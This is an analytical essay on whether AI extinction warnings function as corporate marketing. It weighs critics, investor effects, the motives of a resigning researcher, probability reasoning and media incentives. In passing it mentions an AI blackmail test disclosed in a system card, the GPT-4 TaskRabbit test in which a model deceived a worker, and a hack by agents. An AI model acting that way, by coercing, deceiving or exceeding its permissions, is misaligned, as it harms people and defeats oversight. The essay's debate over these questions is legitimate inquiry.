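The argument that extinction warnings serve AI companies was already common in 2023. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* discussed a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history, and explained it by saying "The paranoia is the marketing." The Nation, crediting the columnist Brian Merchant, asked why Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over regulation if he thought AI so dangerous. That is a fair question about how much regulation he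 would accept, but someone can fear a future superintelligence and still dislike a particular law on today's products.

After Coxon's resignation, commentators revived the argument in several versions. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both real and an advertisement. Serazio reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that people will assume an AI able to wipe out civilisation can handle their emails. Stoller (2026) warns in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that frightened lawmakers may let the people who build AI decide how to regulate it.

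Several of these critics explicitly accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, acted in good faith, and doubts that such claims are "purely cynical marketing ploys". He still suspects that alarm can work as marketing whether or not anyone intends it to.

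Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, calls the warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech's term for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. A reader of the headline would infer that the researchers are trying to sell something, but Seymour writes that he doesn't doubt the good faith of people like Coxon and Hubinger. By the six questions, the headline misrepresents the article. "AI doomsaying doubles as a sales pitch" would have matched it.

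### Do the companies gain?

Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If the threat of extinction sold chatbots, companies would presumably feature it in more commercials. There is at least one exception, a July Anthropic commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI, which Landymore (2026) describes in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Anthropic evidently thought that talk of danger could help its image, perhaps by making the company look more responsible than its rivals.

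Fear might appeal more to investors than to customers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping to sell shares to the public. Two days after Coxon's post, Peck reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that the prospect of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for share prices. AFP was more cautious about the share offerings in its headline, *AI doomsday warnings unlikely to slow IPOs but questions linger* (2026). Even if warnings don't put investors off, they may not attract them, and Lennard notes that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings. Share prices move for many reasons, so a few days of trading can't show whether the warnings attracted investors.

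In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) believes that a decade of extinction talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more every time someone raises the alarm. Investment and alarm have grown together. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, according to a 2024 report cited by Swoboda and colleagues, who offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted investors and frightened people. Marcus could still be right about some of the money, but the two trends alone can't show how much.

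The political effects are just as uncertain. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect them from new competitors, and a general slowdown might protect whoever is ahead. But a company that tells lawmakers its product could kill everyone risks getting rules it doesn't want. In September, Axios described AI companies as "in full panic" about public opinion and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before an election. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries under suspicion, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products.

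So the first step of the marketing argument is plausible for some companies at some times, but nobody has shown that extinction warnings benefit the industry overall.

### What Coxon gave up

Whether a warning helps a company and whether someone gave it for that reason are separate matters. Coxon is a useful case because he had money at stake. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares in the company would have vested, or become his to keep. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". (Four months would mean that he joined in about May, not in July as TechSpot reported.)

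This is good evidence that he wasn't trying to enrich himself through Anthropic, but weaker evidence that he had no financial interest at all, because he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If extinction warnings raise the value of every AI company, as Marcus believes, Coxon might profit from his own warnings. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives too, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote its shares. Bode objects that Coxon spoke up only after making "a small fortune". That may make his decision less courageous, but it also means he had less need to lie for money.

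Others attacked Coxon's record. Marcus rejects Coxon's forecast but defended him against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and against a description of him as an entry-level employee. Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus also considers him a credible witness to what people at both companies believe.

Hubinger's sincerity is harder to test from the outside, because he still works at Anthropic and could gain from its success. He did write that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which someone promoting it would not normally volunteer. A defender of the marketing argument could answer that candour is Anthropic's selling point, and no single statement by an employee can rule that out.

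Warnings from people outside the companies are harder to explain as marketing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, and when Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10%, Hinton called it "not unreasonable". Price cites Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley. Company executives signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics, politicians and others who did not share their financial interests. Academics can have other reasons to give such warnings, including fame and research grants, but the marketing argument does not cite those reasons.

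Some warnings about AI came years before companies were selling chatbots. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* mentions warnings by Nick Bostrom in 2014 and by the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Its subtitle still calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". In the text, Ball argues more carefully that the industry has set the terms of the debate by building on much older stories about intelligent machines. Jacobin adds that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. If so, that fear helped create the company and existed before the company could make use of it.

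### A rival explanation

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied media coverage of technology for two decades, is as critical of extinction headlines as Ball or Lennard, but mainly blames different people. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she traces the warnings to two overlapping movements, rationalism, which began in online forums devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to work out which donations do the most good. She says three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, are responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

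Her account conflicts with the marketing argument that companies spread fear because it helps them build AI. She describes campaigners spreading fear because they want to pause or stop the companies' work. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, as saying that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, the ideas passed from the movements to the companies, which makes it more likely that executives sincerely believe them. But Habryka may have exaggerated, since he was describing his own community's importance.

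Campaigners have their own interests. An organisation whose donors pay it to prevent extinction would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Weiss-Blatt points out that the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. Readers deserve the answers, but could not tell from them whether the warning was right.

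### From a motive to a false claim

The marketing argument is weakest at its last step, which treats a company's interest in a warning as evidence that the warning is false. Suppose a company that sells water filters announces that a town's tap water contains lead. The company would profit from the claim, and that is a good reason to have an independent laboratory test the water, but it is no evidence that the water is clean.

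Probability theory makes the point more exact. After hearing a warning, a reader should update as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the warning if the danger is real ÷ probability of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 5%, not drop to zero. If the company is twice as likely to give the warning when the danger is real, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. To go below 5%, the reader would need evidence against the danger itself.

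The same standard applies to reassurance. Nick Clegg was in charge of global affairs at Meta, which also develops AI, when he expressed scepticism about speculative predictions of AI's future capabilities. Meta could benefit if regulators thought there was little to fear. The US military has its own interest in AI, and *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning in September 2026. A reader who discounts Hubinger because of his employer should discount Clegg for the same reason, and would then have to judge the arguments on their merits.

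Ball has a better objection, about expertise rather than motives. He complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his figure, which he thought looked "plucked out of thin air". Building language models teaches a researcher what they can do, but not necessarily how wars, economies or biological weapons work. Marcus makes the same distinction about Coxon. Price would answer that experts on new dangers never have large samples, and that the *Challenger* engineers didn't either. But those engineers were predicting the failure of seals they had designed, and Price concedes that the link between the experts and the danger is much less direct for AI. This disagreement is about the quality of the evidence, so it could change how likely a reader should think extinction is.

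### What the press gains

News outlets can also benefit from alarming articles, and Weiss-Blatt gives three examples that drew large audiences. According to Microsoft's chief technology officer, a 2023 *New York Times* article about a disturbing conversation with the company's Bing chatbot was among the most-read in the newspaper's history. A *Guardian* journalist wrote that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. An essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared.

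A critic of alarming coverage picked out these few successes, which leave out any alarming articles that nobody read. The Bing article was also about a present chatbot's behaviour, so it shows the appeal of strange machines, not of extinction. Messages about extinction came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' test of campaign messages, so fear of it doesn't always win people over. Still, the examples fit what journalists told Weiss-Blatt about the appeal of bad news. One of the headlines she quotes, "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!", combines superintelligence, robots and malice.

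Ball expects articles predicting doom or utopia to get more attention than one presenting AI as a useful tool that also produces a lot of rubbish. As an example of utopian predictions, he cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade left drug developers in despair.

A second incentive is to save time. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, writes that shallow or sensational stories about technology take fewer resources to produce. Company documents reduce the work further. Quanta Magazine points out that companies volunteered their system cards, and suggests that they might make a product sound scarier than it is because the retellings are "the best advertising money can't buy". GPT-4's system card supports this suspicion, since it left out the researchers' help in the TaskRabbit test. Claude Opus 4's system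 card fits the suspicion less well, because Anthropic used it to disclose the conditions of its blackmail test.

Journalists who depend on companies have more often written cheerful stories than alarming ones. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product were mostly positive. Companies that want good publicity can offer reporters a product launch every few weeks, while researchers rarely resign over the risk of human extinction.

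Interviewers sometimes let a warning pass unexamined. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*, Ball reports, the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the hack by OpenAI's agents, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. But Ball, Lennard, Seymour, Stoller and Serazio all published objections to the companies' story within about a month of Coxon's post, so the press did not simply repeat it. Most of this scepticism appeared in opinion pieces, though, and readers who saw only the news headlines could easily have missed it.

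The press therefore has an incentive to alarm readers with some stories and reassure them with others. It has the least incentive to report on something like a biased loan program, which is neither thrilling nor terrifying. No company will issue a press release about the program's bias, and a reporter may need months to prove it. Bode accuses news outlets of using doomsday stories to chase clicks without challenging the powerful. But investigating present harms is expensive, and an editor who dropped every extinction headline would still have to find the money to do it.
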